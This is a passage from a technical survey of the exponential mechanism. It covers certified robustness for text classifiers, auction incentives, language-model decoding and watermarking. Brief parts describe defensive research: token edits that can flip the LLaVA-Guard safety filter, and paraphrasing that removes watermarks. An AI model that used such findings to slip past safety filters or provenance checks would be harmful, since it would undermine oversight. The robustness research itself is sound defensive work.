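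A certificate can also use more information than the vote shares. The same 2023 overview describes double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second, truncated kind of noise. For some base classifiers, but not all, it can certify l2 radii of order √d, which would keep the l-infinity radius from shrinking as d grows. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses only vote shares but adds different amounts of noise to different pixels.

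For Gaussian noise, the bound on the l2 radius cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) is about 5σ for any number of pixels d. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise, and for Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√d. The paper's conclusion that the l2 radius diminishes as d grows is therefore easy to misread.

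Gaussian noise is still the standard choice, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the l2 certificate of Cohen and colleagues. But *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding some of the noisy copies can invalidate this certificate. If a filter discards nine copies out of ten and the classifier labels 90% of the rest "stop", only 9% of all copies are both kept and labelled "stop". The share that the filter keeps plays the same role as the normaliser in the exponential mechanism, and an attack can change it.

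The usual formula remains valid if the kept copies form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Discarding pictures with values outside the valid range is therefore safe, but keeping only the copies that the base classifier labels with high confidence may not be. In a one-dimensional example by Khilji and colleagues, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives a radius of exactly 0.10.

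## Certifying text by replacing, masking or deleting words

WordDP gives more weight to sentences that barely change the classifier's scores, but when the candidate set is shared, this weighting never yields an additional certificate. Most competing methods replace, mask or delete words by a fixed rule that does not use the classifier's scores. Their certificates depend on how often the clean and attacked texts produce the same random copies.

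### Uniform replacement

*SAFER* gives every word a synonym list and a replacement list. The synonym list holds the close synonyms that the attacker may use. The replacement list holds up to 100 related words by default. To make a random copy of a text, the defence replaces each word with one chosen uniformly at random from its replacement list, independently of the other words.

For example, suppose the attacker can only change "good" to "fine". The replacement list for "good" is good, fine, nice, great and decent. The list for "fine" is good, fine, nice, okay and decent. The lists share four of their five words, so the overlap is 80%. Copies with one of those four words are equally likely for both texts and get the same labels. The attack only replaces the 20% of copies that contain "great" with copies that contain "okay". At worst, the base classifier labels every "great" copy positive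 and every "okay" copy negative. A vote of 80% positive to 20% negative on the clean text then becomes 60% to 40%, so the label stays positive.

If the attacker may change R words, the program finds each word's overlap with its worst synonym and multiplies the R smallest overlaps, o₁ to o_R. The result is the fraction of copies that the two texts are sure to share. The label is safe if

$$p_A-p_B>2q,\qquad q=1-o_1o_2\cdots o_R ,$$

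where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up. With two words that each have an overlap of 80%, q is 0.36 and the lead must exceed 72 percentage points, so a vote of 80% to 20% no longer passes. *SAFER* proves that no bound based only on these two shares can be tighter.

This is PixelDP's condition with ε = 0 and δ = q. WordDP instead uses δ = 0 and a positive ε.

The product of the overlaps shrinks quickly in long texts. If every overlap were 99%, an attacker who could change 100 words would leave only 37% of copies shared, and certification would require an impossible lead of 127 points. Yet *SAFER* certifies most IMDB reviews even when the attacker may change every word, so most words must have an overlap of exactly 100%. This happens because the program links words through chains of synonyms and, if a linked group has no more than 100 words, gives every member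 the whole group as its replacement list. For those words, SAFER samples uniformly from a shared set.

The maximum list length, K, sets the balance between accuracy and stability. The results below are for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| K | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

At K = 20, the program cuts many groups short and their lists overlap only partly. At K = 1,000, nearly every correct prediction gets a certificate, but the replacements differ so much in meaning from the original words that the classifier makes many more mistakes. On Amazon product reviews, with five classes, certified accuracy was only 24.9%, though this was higher than the 14.0% and 12.4% reached by the two earlier deterministic methods in the comparison.

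### Random masking

SAFER's proof holds only if every synonym the attacker uses is on the defender's list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this assumption unrealistic, since attackers can generate synonyms with a language model or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, replaces randomly chosen words with a blank marker and takes a vote over many such copies. Its proof lets the attacker change a word into anything, as long as the number of altered words stays within a limit.

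If a copy hides every altered word, it looks the same whether it came from the clean text or the attacked one. Suppose the text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker alters d. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the words to keep, and $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of them avoid all the altered words. The share of copies in which at least one altered word is visible is therefore

$$v=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}.$$

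No label can lose more than v, the share of masked copies in which at least one altered word is visible. For a 40-word text with 90% of its words masked, each copy keeps four words. If the attacker alters five words, v is 43%, so a label with more than 93% of the vote keeps its majority. If the program masks only half the words, a single altered word is visible in half the copies, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate.

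The bound can be improved, because a class can lose only votes that it had. Zeng and colleagues multiply v by β. Among the copies in which an altered position is visible, β is the share that voted for the class on the clean text. The exact β depends on which words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues approximate it with the class's overall vote share, as does *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence that also uses masking.

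That approximation can be too generous. Attackers tend to choose informative words, and copies that keep those words are probably classified correctly more often than average. In the 40-word example with an overall share of 90%, the approximation gives the class 52% of the vote after five changes, which passes. But if β is 1, only 47% is guaranteed and the label could change.

Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of AG News texts are certifiably robust to any change of five words. For SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the figure is two words. *MaskPure* lists RanMASK's results on AG News at several masking rates. The last column below is a new calculation from the formula, using a text length of 43 words, about the average in AG News.

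| Words masked | Accuracy | Median certified changes | Copies that hide that many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 40% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 36% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 48% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 60% |

A certificate is valid only if the last column is above 50%, because the attacker may control the votes of all the other copies. The top three rows do not meet this condition, but each would with one fewer change. The published counts may therefore be one too high, in which case the headline result for AG News would be four words rather than five.

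Zeng and colleagues also tried weighted masking, in which the program's chance of hiding each word depends on the probability a language model gives that word. They present it as a defense against actual attacks. The counting argument doesn't apply to it, because altering a word can change the language model's probabilities and so change which words the program hides.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents in a search, where an attacker edits a document to raise its rank.

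### Reordering, insertion and deletion

SAFER and RanMASK require the attacked text to have the same number of words in the same positions as the original. Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, also covers reordering, insertion and deletion. It represents a text as a list of word embeddings and a list of positions, and adds a different kind of randomness for each type of attack.

For substitution, Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by similarity and makes the closer ones more likely. Each step down the ranking lowers the probability by a factor of e^ε. The size of an attack is the sum of the ranks of the substitutes, and the certified radius is the larger of

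$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac1\varepsilon\ln(1-p_A+p_B).$$

The left-hand formula is PixelDP's condition with δ = 0, and the right-hand formula is the Rényi bound for Laplace noise. With ε = 0.1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 16. The attacker could replace 16 words with their nearest synonyms, or one word with its sixteenth-nearest synonym.

This treats a substitution as a step along a line, so that replacing "good" with its nearest synonym changes every other candidate's rank by at most one. In real synonym lists, a word could rank second for "good" and fortieth for "fine", even if "fine" is the nearest synonym of "good". The certificate is reliable only where the lists fit the line model.

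Zhang and colleagues criticise SAFER and WordDP for assuming that all synonyms are equally likely. This doesn't describe WordDP, which weights whole sentences by the classifier's scores. In SAFER, the defender chooses the uniform distribution, and this choice involves no assumption about the attacker because the certificate covers every permitted synonym, however likely it is. The criticism is useful where it concerns accuracy, because close synonyms are more likely to preserve a text's meaning.

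The comparison used the same synonym sets and models for both methods, with 500 texts per dataset. The table gives certified accuracy at the lowest of three noise levels.

| Dataset and model | SAFER | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| AG News, BERT | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| Amazon, BERT | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| IMDB, BERT | 86.4% | 89.6% |

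Text-CRS did better in five of the six cases, although with 500 texts a difference of one or two points could be chance. The comparison also doesn't set a common attack size for the two methods. SAFER counts replaced words, while Text-CRS adds up ranks, and Text-CRS's certified accuracy falls as the permitted total rises.

To certify against reordering, Text-CRS shuffles words within groups or, at the extreme, across the whole text. After a full shuffle, every ordering of the same words produces the same distribution of random copies, so any lead for the top label is enough to certify it against any reordering. This works for the same reason as sampling from a shared candidate set. Shuffling reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, presumably because the words alone are usually enough to identify a text's topic or sentiment.

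For both deletion and insertion, the program shuffles the text. For deletion, it also blanks out each word with a fixed probability. For insertion, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings and uses Cohen and colleagues' certified radius. It is hard to tell which word insertions that radius covers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an LSTM with a radius of 0.2 can withstand only about 7% of random insertions drawn from the three nearest neighbours of existing words, while BERT with a radius of 2 can withstand about 53% of those drawn from the five nearest.

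The paper's headline improvement of 64 percentage points over SAFER is an average over five published attacks. SAFER has a certificate only for the one that uses substitution, so it counts as 0% on the other four. On the substitution attack alone, Text-CRS averaged 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

Deleting words instead of masking them gives a certificate against insertions without using embeddings. Suppose the program deletes each word with probability 0.9 and the top class gets 95% of the vote on the clean text. If an attacker inserts r words, the program deletes all of them in a fraction 0.9^r of copies. Those copies have the same distribution as random copies of the clean text, so the class keeps at least 0.95 × 0.9^r of the vote, which is 56% for r = 5.

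The calculation for substitutions is the same as for masking. The program deletes all r altered words in a fraction 0.9^r of copies, and the class could lose its votes in all the others. The class therefore keeps at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.9^r) of the votes, which is 54% for five substitutions and 48% for six. Substitutions are the worst case here, so the label is safe against any five insertions, deletions or substitutions, in any combination.

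Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps about the same number of words from every long text. On IMDB, with a minimum deletion rate of 90%, it keeps about 23 words on average, so a 1,000-word review has a deletion rate of 97.7%. If the top class still had 95% of the vote at that rate, the certificate would cover 25 substitutions instead of five.

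A deletion rate that depends on the input creates the kind of problem that invalidated WordDP's proof, because an attacker who inserts words lengthens the text and so changes the rate. Huang and colleagues account for this change in their proof. For each possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, the program computes the new length and rate. The new rate makes some copies more likely and others less likely, depending only on how many words they keep. Huang and colleagues then look for the worst base classifier, much as in the Neyman–Pearson argument for Gaussian noise, although their bound isn't always tight.

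A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find the best number of words to keep for each group. Huang and colleagues compared both versions with RanMASK and with CERT-ED, an earlier method that deletes words at a fixed rate. All four used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the base classifier, with 4,000 copies per certificate. RanMASK masked words at a rate of 90%, CERT-ED deleted them at the same rate, and AdaptDel deleted them at a rate of at least 90%. The table gives the average number of certified edits, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

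| Dataset | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 0.61 (57.2%) | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB | 2.33 (86.9%) | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin emails | 5.09 (97.7%) | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN, unreliable news | 4.83 (97.9%) | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

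RanMASK's figures count only substitutions, so its guarantee is weaker than the others at the same number.

Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million. On IMDB and Yelp, AdaptDel+ covered slightly fewer texts than CERT-ED by the same kind of measure.

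Adapting the deletion rate did not clearly help against actual attacks. On 200 IMDB reviews, the substitution attack TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5% and CERT-ED's from 88.0% to 53.0%. Adapting the rate saved time because it made the copies of long texts shorter. Certifying an IMDB review took 2.9 seconds with AdaptDel and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

All these methods count edits the same way whether or not they change the text's meaning. Adding "not" to a review is one edit, and a certificate against insertions guarantees that the label stays the same even when it should change.

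### Text and images together

Some systems read text and images together, so an attacker can alter both. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't cover such a joint attack. Suppose a label has 75% of the vote, and an attack on either the text or the image can take away at most 20 percentage points. The label keeps at least 55% under either attack alone, but the two together might leave it with only 35%.

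*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies against changes to the text and the image at once. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces some tokens (words or word fragments) with random ones from the whole vocabulary. The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson argument to pairs of noisy text and noisy image, ranked by how much more likely the attack makes them. With text alone, many noisy copies tie in the ranking, which complicates the calculation. The Gaussian noise breaks the ties, so the program only has to find a single threshold.

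The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. The test used 400 cases from a collection of hateful memes, chosen because the text and the image were each safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker could append tokens to the text and alter the image within an l2 bound. The averages below cover the 100 cases that at least one method could certify.

| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
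|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

If the attacker could also replace existing tokens, the hybrid certificate covered 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for text alone. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe request safe.

These results depend on an unusually low threshold. The filter labels a request unsafe if more than 0.0046% (about one in 22,000) of its noisy copies get that label. An attacker therefore has to eliminate almost every "unsafe" vote, which makes certificates much easier to obtain. But the filter also blocks a harmless request if that small a share of its copies is labeled unsafe.

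Masking works badly against appended text. The program corrupts each appended token with a probability of 25%, so masking would hide three appended tokens at once in only 1.6% of copies, and a certificate would need a clean share above 98.4%. Random replacement can turn any token into any other, so the clean and attacked requests can produce the same copies even though no tokens are hidden.

In a separate test on census records, when two categories such as occupation were changed, the method certified no records beyond an l2 distance of 0.75 for the numerical fields. With no categories changed, it still certified over 30% of records at 1.9. The method is slow on large models. Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

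### What each method requires

| Method | Random step | Attacks covered | What the defender must know | How the certificate works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordDP | Draws sentences, weighted by classifier scores | Synonym substitution | Synonym lists | Privacy inequality; valid only for shared candidate sets |
| SAFER | Replaces words uniformly | Synonym substitution | Synonym lists | Overlap of replacement lists |
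| RanMASK | Hides words uniformly | Any change to a limited number of words | Maximum number of altered words | Chance that a copy hides every altered word |
| Text-CRS | Favours close synonyms; shuffles, blanks or adds noise | Substitution, reordering, insertion, deletion | Type of attack, word embeddings and, for substitution, synonym lists | A separate radius for each type of attack |
| AdaptDel | Deletes words at a rate set by length | Substitution, insertion, deletion | Maximum number of edits | Worst case for each combination of edits |
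| Hybrid smoothing | Replaces tokens; adds Gaussian noise | Token changes with l2 changes to an image or other numbers | Limits for both parts | Joint worst case for both kinds of noise |

The published figures cannot rank all six, because the models, datasets and permitted attacks differ. Neither Text-CRS nor AdaptDel was tested against WordDP.

The results suggest that weighting is worth having when the score depends only on the words, because a program can then draw each word separately without running the classifier. Text-CRS's substitution step works this way, as an exponential mechanism for each word with minus the synonym's rank as the score. So does hybrid smoothing's token replacement, which is also an exponential mechanism because it is randomised response over a whole vocabulary. WordDP's score depends on the classifier's output for the whole sentence, so it can't draw words separately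 without running the classifier. Similarity weights may also be better than uniform ones, because they keep copies closer to the original meaning. Testing that would require running both on the same classifier, with the same limit on the number of replaced words.

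## Other uses: truthful auctions and word choice in language models

An auction that sets its price from the bids gives bidders a reason to lie about what they would pay. McSherry and Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism partly to weaken that incentive, since a bidder can't gain much by lying if one bid barely changes the outcome.

### What a lie can gain

Suppose the pumpkin seller now has 300 customers, of whom 200 will pay up to 100 cents and 100 will pay up to 301. If everyone bids honestly, a price of 100 earns 30,000 cents and a price of 301 earns 30,100, so a seller who always picks the price that earns the most charges 301. If one of the high bidders bids only 100, the revenue at 301 drops to 29,799. The seller then charges 100, and the liar buys a pumpkin for 201 cents less than it is worth to them.

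With the exponential mechanism, the same lie gains the bidder very little. If the candidate prices are 100 and 301 cents, with ε = 0.1 and Δ = 301, the mechanism chooses the lower price with probability 49.6% when the bidder is honest and 50.8% when they lie, so the lie gains them 2.5 cents on average. Choosing the price at random in this way costs the seller about 50 cents on average, out of 30,100 cents.

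For a general bound, suppose every outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder. Let U be the bidder's expected benefit from an honest bid and U′ the expected benefit from a lie. The two sets of bids differ in one entry, so they are neighbours, and the inequality for averages that PixelDP applies to class scores gives U′ ≤ e^ε·U. Subtracting U from both sides gives

$$U'-U\;\le\;(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,U\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}-1 .$$

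For ε = 0.1, the gain is at most 0.105 times the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A course lecture, *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), gives the slightly smaller bound ε. Applying the inequality to the bidder's losses as well as their benefits lowers the bound further, to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or about 0.05. The high bidder has 201 cents at stake, so the three bounds range from about 10 to 21 cents, well above the actual gain of 2.5 cents.

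If k bidders lie together, kε replaces ε in the bound, which holds even if they pay one another. If the seller runs several auctions, the values of ε add up. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, point out that exactly truthful auctions generally offer no protection against collusion and can stop being truthful when combined. The protection against groups is modest, though. With ε = 0.1 and ten colluders, the simple bound is 1.72, which exceeds the range of benefits, so it rules out nothing. The tighter version gives 0.46.

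Pai and Roth also calculate revenue when n bidders each value an item at between 0 and 1. Restricting the prices to multiples of 1/n costs at most 1 in revenue, because each buyer pays at most 1/n less. The exponential mechanism then loses an amount proportional to ln(n)/ε, while an earlier, exactly truthful auction loses an amount proportional to √n. With ε = 0.1 and a million bidders, the exponential mechanism loses at most 369 with 99% confidence, while √n is 1,000. With 10,000 bidders, that bound is 277 and √n is 100. These figures leave out the unknown constant in front of √n, but they suggest that the exponential mechanism needs a large market to lose less revenue than the earlier auction.

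### Honesty gains little too

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that the same bound applies to every bid, including an honest one. If no bid can improve a bidder's result by more than a small amount, bidders have almost no reason to prefer honesty. Nissim et al. add that lying can be the best strategy whatever the other bidders do, and that this may hurt the seller.

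In the two-price auction, a high bidder who bids 100 cents lowers the revenue from a price of 301 cents and leaves the revenue from a price of 100 unchanged, so lying always makes the lower price more likely. Suppose there are 200 high bidders and 200 low bidders. If everyone is honest, the price is 301 with a probability of 97%, and the seller expects about 59,500 cents. A single high bidder gains only a third of a cent on average by lying, but if all 200 lie, the price is almost certainly 100 and the seller earns about 40,000 cents.

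Pai and Roth describe a partial fix: make bids binding. Everyone who bids at least the chosen price must then buy, so a bidder who overstates their value may have to overpay. This doesn't stop the high bidders here from understating their values, and they had nothing to gain from buying at a price of 301 anyway.

Nissim and colleagues' remedy is a lottery between two procedures. Most of the time, the seller uses the exponential mechanism. With a small probability q, the seller instead draws a price at random, ignoring the bids, and holds everyone to what they said. Those who bid at least that price must buy, and the others cannot. Someone who values the item at 0.8 but bids 0.5 would then miss the chance to buy at 0.6. Let c be the least that a lie costs on average under the random price. Honesty is the best strategy if

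$$q\,c\;\ge\;2\varepsilon ,$$

because 2ε is more than a lie can gain from the exponential mechanism when ε is at most 1.

This requires a very small ε. With eleven equally likely prices from 0 to 1, a lie costs the bidder at least one price step of 0.1 at one of the prices, so c is 1/110. If q is 10%, ε can be at most 0.00045. With such a small ε, the exponential mechanism chooses almost uniformly at random unless the market is very large. For a million bidders, Nissim and colleagues' theorem sets q at about 7% and guarantees an average revenue per bidder within 0.21 of the best possible. For 100 million bidders, the shortfall is at most 0.025.

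The remedy also applies to decisions other than prices. A town that uses families' reported addresses to decide where to build schools could usually let each family choose a school, but occasionally assign the one that best fits the address it reported. This weakens privacy, because a forced purchase or school assignment reveals something about what the person reported.

### Payments that make honesty exact

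In *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, Huang and Kannan (2012) keep the mechanism private and charge each participant an amount that makes bidding truthfully exactly optimal. An outcome's score is the total value that participants' bids assign to it. Each participant values every outcome between 0 and 1, so Δ = 1.

Let B be the total value that the other participants place on the chosen outcome, and let N be the normaliser that the mechanism would have without participant i's bid. Participant i pays

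$$p_i=\frac2\varepsilon\ln N-\mathbb{E}[B]-\frac2\varepsilon S ,$$

where S is the entropy of the random choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the outcomes.

The proof uses a fact from physics. Of all the ways to choose an outcome at random, the exponential mechanism gives the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total value}]+\frac2\varepsilon S .$$

Participant i's true expected value minus the payment equals i's true value plus the others' stated value, plus 2S/ε, minus a term that i's bid cannot affect. Apart from that last term, the mechanism maximises exactly this quantity when i bids honestly. A lie makes the mechanism maximise something else, so it cannot leave i better off.

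Suppose a town will build either a pool or a library. One resident values the pool at 0.8 and the library at 0. The others together value the pool at 0 and the library at 0.5. With ε = 2, the results depend on what the resident claims the pool is worth.

| Claimed value of the pool | Chance of the pool | Payment | Benefit after payment | Benefit if nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 0 | 0.302 | 0.302 |
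| 0.8 (honest) | 57.4% | 0.079 | 0.380 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 0.122 | 0.376 | 0.498 |

Without payments, the resident gains by exaggerating. With them, honesty is best.

As ε grows, the entropy term vanishes and the mechanism almost always picks the outcome with the highest total value. The payment becomes that of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss their participation causes others. When a single item is for sale, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

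The result requires the score to be the participants' total value, so it doesn't help the pumpkin seller, whose score is revenue. Participants benefit only on average, and the resident pays 0.079 even if the town builds the library. The payments could also reveal other people's bids. Huang and Kannan suggest showing each payment only to the person who owes it and adding Laplace noise, which doesn't change the incentives because it averages zero. They give efficient methods for calculating the outcome and payments in some cases, such as auctions of several items, but not in general.

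### Softmax sampling

In physics, the exponential mechanism's formula gives the probability that a gas particle is in each of its energy states at a given temperature. Language models use the same formula to choose words, with a setting that is also called temperature.

A language model writes a text one token at a time. (The rest of this section says "word" for simplicity.) At each step, the model gives every word y in its vocabulary a score u(y), known as a logit. Softmax sampling at temperature T then picks word y with probability

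$$p(y)=\frac{e^{u(y)/T}}{\sum_{y'}e^{u(y')/T}} .$$

Sampling a word from a softmax at temperature T is the exponential mechanism with the vocabulary as the candidate set. If each score changes by at most d, then Δ = d, and matching 1/T with ε/(2Δ) gives ε = 2d/T. Each word's log-probability therefore changes by at most 2d/T, with up to d/T from its weight and up to d/T from the normaliser. At T = 1 and d = 0.1, each word's probability rises or falls by a factor of at most e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. A lower temperature favours the highest-scoring words more strongly but weakens the bound.

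The Gumbel-noise version of the exponential mechanism works here too. It adds independent noise to each u(y)/T and picks the word with the highest total. Gumbel noise is −ln E, where E is a random waiting time with an average of 1 from the exponential distribution, the usual model for the time until a radioactive atom decays. The word with the highest u(y)/T − ln E also has the smallest E/e^(u(y)/T), which is itself an exponential waiting time with rate e^(u(y)/T). The probability that a given word has the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

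### Permute-and-flip

McKenna and Sheldon (2020), in *Permute-and-Flip*, found a selection rule with the same privacy guarantee that tends to pick better candidates. For words, it works as follows:

1. Find the best score, u*.
2. Put the words in a random order.
3. Go through them in that order, flipping a coin for each word that lands heads with probability exp((u(y) − u*)/T).
4. Return the first word whose coin lands heads.

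The procedure always ends, because the best word's coin is certain to land heads.

Suppose two words have scores that differ by 3, and T = 1. Softmax picks the worse word with probability 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047. Permute-and-flip picks it only if it comes first in the order, which has probability 1/2, and its coin lands heads, which has probability e^(−3) ≈ 0.050. It therefore picks the worse word with probability about 0.025. The average loss in score is 0.142 with softmax and 0.075 with permute-and-flip.

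Softmax can use the same coins by drawing a word at random, flipping its coin, and putting the word back if the coin lands tails. Permute-and-flip doesn't put the word back, so a low-scoring word has only one chance to be chosen.

In the earlier vote, with counts of 30, 28 and 10 and ε = 1, the exponential mechanism picks the second candidate 26.9% of the time and permute-and-flip picks it 18.4% of the time. If one voter switches from the first candidate to the second, the two tie at 29 and both rules pick the second 50% of the time. Its probability rises by a factor of 1.86 under the exponential mechanism and 2.72 under permute-and-flip, which is e^ε, the most that privacy allows. McKenna and Sheldon designed permute-and-flip to give weaker candidates as little probability as the privacy inequality permits, which leaves more for the best one.

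Permute-and-flip provably never has a larger expected loss than the exponential mechanism, and it is never more likely to exceed any given loss. Its expected loss can be as little as half as large. In tests on five datasets with 1,024 candidates each, it reduced the expected loss by close to a factor of two at useful levels of accuracy. The gain in privacy was smaller. In one test, permute-and-flip cut the expected loss by a factor of 1.84, but the exponential mechanism could have matched it with an ε 1.27 times as large.

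The gain depends on the total weight of the weaker candidates. Suppose one word is best and a very large number of equally weak words have a combined weight of w times the best word's. McKenna and Sheldon's formulas then give these chances of picking a weak word.

| Combined weight w | Softmax | Permute-and-flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 90.0% |

Permute-and-flip therefore helps most where the model strongly favours one word. Where many continuations are plausible, permute-and-flip and softmax are nearly the same, because softmax would rarely draw the same weak word twice.

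Ding, Kifer and colleagues (2021), in *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise*, show that the same rule can be run by adding an independent exponential waiting time with an average of 1 to each u(y)/T and picking the word with the highest total. The noise is never negative, so the best word's total is always at least u*/T. Another word's total reaches u*/T with probability exp((u(y) − u*)/T), which is the chance that its coin lands heads. The time left in an exponential wait does not depend on the time already waited, so among the words that reach u*/T, the amounts by which they exceed it all have the same distribution, and each word is equally likely to win. Picking the first head in a random order also gives each word whose coin lands heads an equal chance.

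The names are confusing because adding exponential noise gives permute-and-flip, while adding Gumbel noise gives the exponential mechanism. Ding and colleagues note that some sources had mixed them up.

The exponential mechanism has ε-bounded range, which reduces the lead that a certificate requires from e^(2ε) to e^ε. Permute-and-flip lacks this property. For example, at T = 1, one word's score might rise by 0.05 while another's falls by 0.05, so that the first word goes from 0.05 behind to 0.05 ahead and ε = 0.1. The ratio of their probabilities then changes by a factor of e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 under softmax, but by 1.22, close to e^(2ε), under permute-and-flip. A certificate based on permute-and-flip would therefore need a larger lead, even though the rule is just as private.

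### A decoder and a watermark

*Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) uses the permute-and-flip rule as a decoder, the part of a language model that chooses words based on their scores. The rule has the same stability bound as softmax, 2d/T. Other common decoders have no such bound. Greedy decoding always takes the top word, so a tiny change in the scores can change its choice. Top-k sampling considers only the k best words, so a tiny change can make a word possible that previously had zero probability. WordDP has the same problem because its candidate sets change.

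The main tests used Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to continue web texts and answer questions. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the words of a text. A perplexity of 9 means a typical probability of one in nine per word.

| Task and model | Temperature | Softmax | Permute-and-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web texts, Llama-2 | 1.0 | 12.47 | 8.94 |
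| Web texts, Llama-2 | 0.8 | 4.23 | 3.54 |
| Questions, Llama-2 chat version | 1.0 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| Questions, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 1.0 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

Lower perplexity does not always mean better text. Greedy decoding reached a perplexity of 1.14 on the web texts, but 56% of its five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 3% for permute-and-flip and 2% for softmax at T = 1.

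Softmax would get most of the improvement at T = 1 from a small reduction in temperature. If the logarithm of perplexity changes linearly between the two temperatures in the table, softmax would reach a perplexity of 8.94 at a temperature of about 0.94, where its stability bound is 2.13d instead of 2d. At equal perplexity on web texts, permute-and-flip is therefore only about 6% more stable by this measure.

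The noise version can also carry a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that identifies text from a particular model. The program replaces the random noise with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key and the last few words. For each word y, it computes a number r(y) between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the highest u(y)/T − ln r(y). Because −ln r(y) behaves like exponential noise, the choice looks like ordinary permute-and-flip to anyone without the key.

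Someone with the key can recompute r for each word of a suspect text and add up the values of −ln r. In unmarked text, each word contributes 1 on average. Marked text scores higher because words with a small r were more likely to be chosen. For 200 scored words, a threshold of about 234 would flag 1% of unmarked texts, if no sequence of preceding words repeats.

The signal depends on how much choice the model had, so text that it recites from memory carries none. If ten words are equally likely at every step, each chosen word adds 2.93 on average, and 200 words total about 586. If the model has only two options at each step, with scores 3 apart, each chosen word adds 1.10 on average, and 200 words total about 220, which is below the threshold.

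Zhao and colleagues compared their watermark with two others. Scott Aaronson's Gumbel watermark applies the same idea to softmax. The green-red watermark randomly labels part of the vocabulary green at each step and slightly raises those words' scores. The table gives the share of marked texts that each method detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Texts | Green-red | Gumbel | Permute-and-flip |
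|---|---|---|---|
| Web texts, Llama-2 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Answers, Llama-2 chat version | 59.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| Web texts after paraphrasing by another model | 5.7% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Web texts with 30% of words deleted | 48.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |

On unaltered web texts, permute-and-flip had a perplexity of 8.3, against 11.4 for the Gumbel watermark and 16.6 for the green-red one, with almost the same detection rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance between perplexity and detection. The results for answers to questions do not support this, since the Gumbel watermark's detection rate there was about five percentage points higher at practically the same perplexity (1.70 against 1.69). After paraphrasing, all three methods missed the watermark in more than half of the texts.

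### From scores to prompts and whole texts

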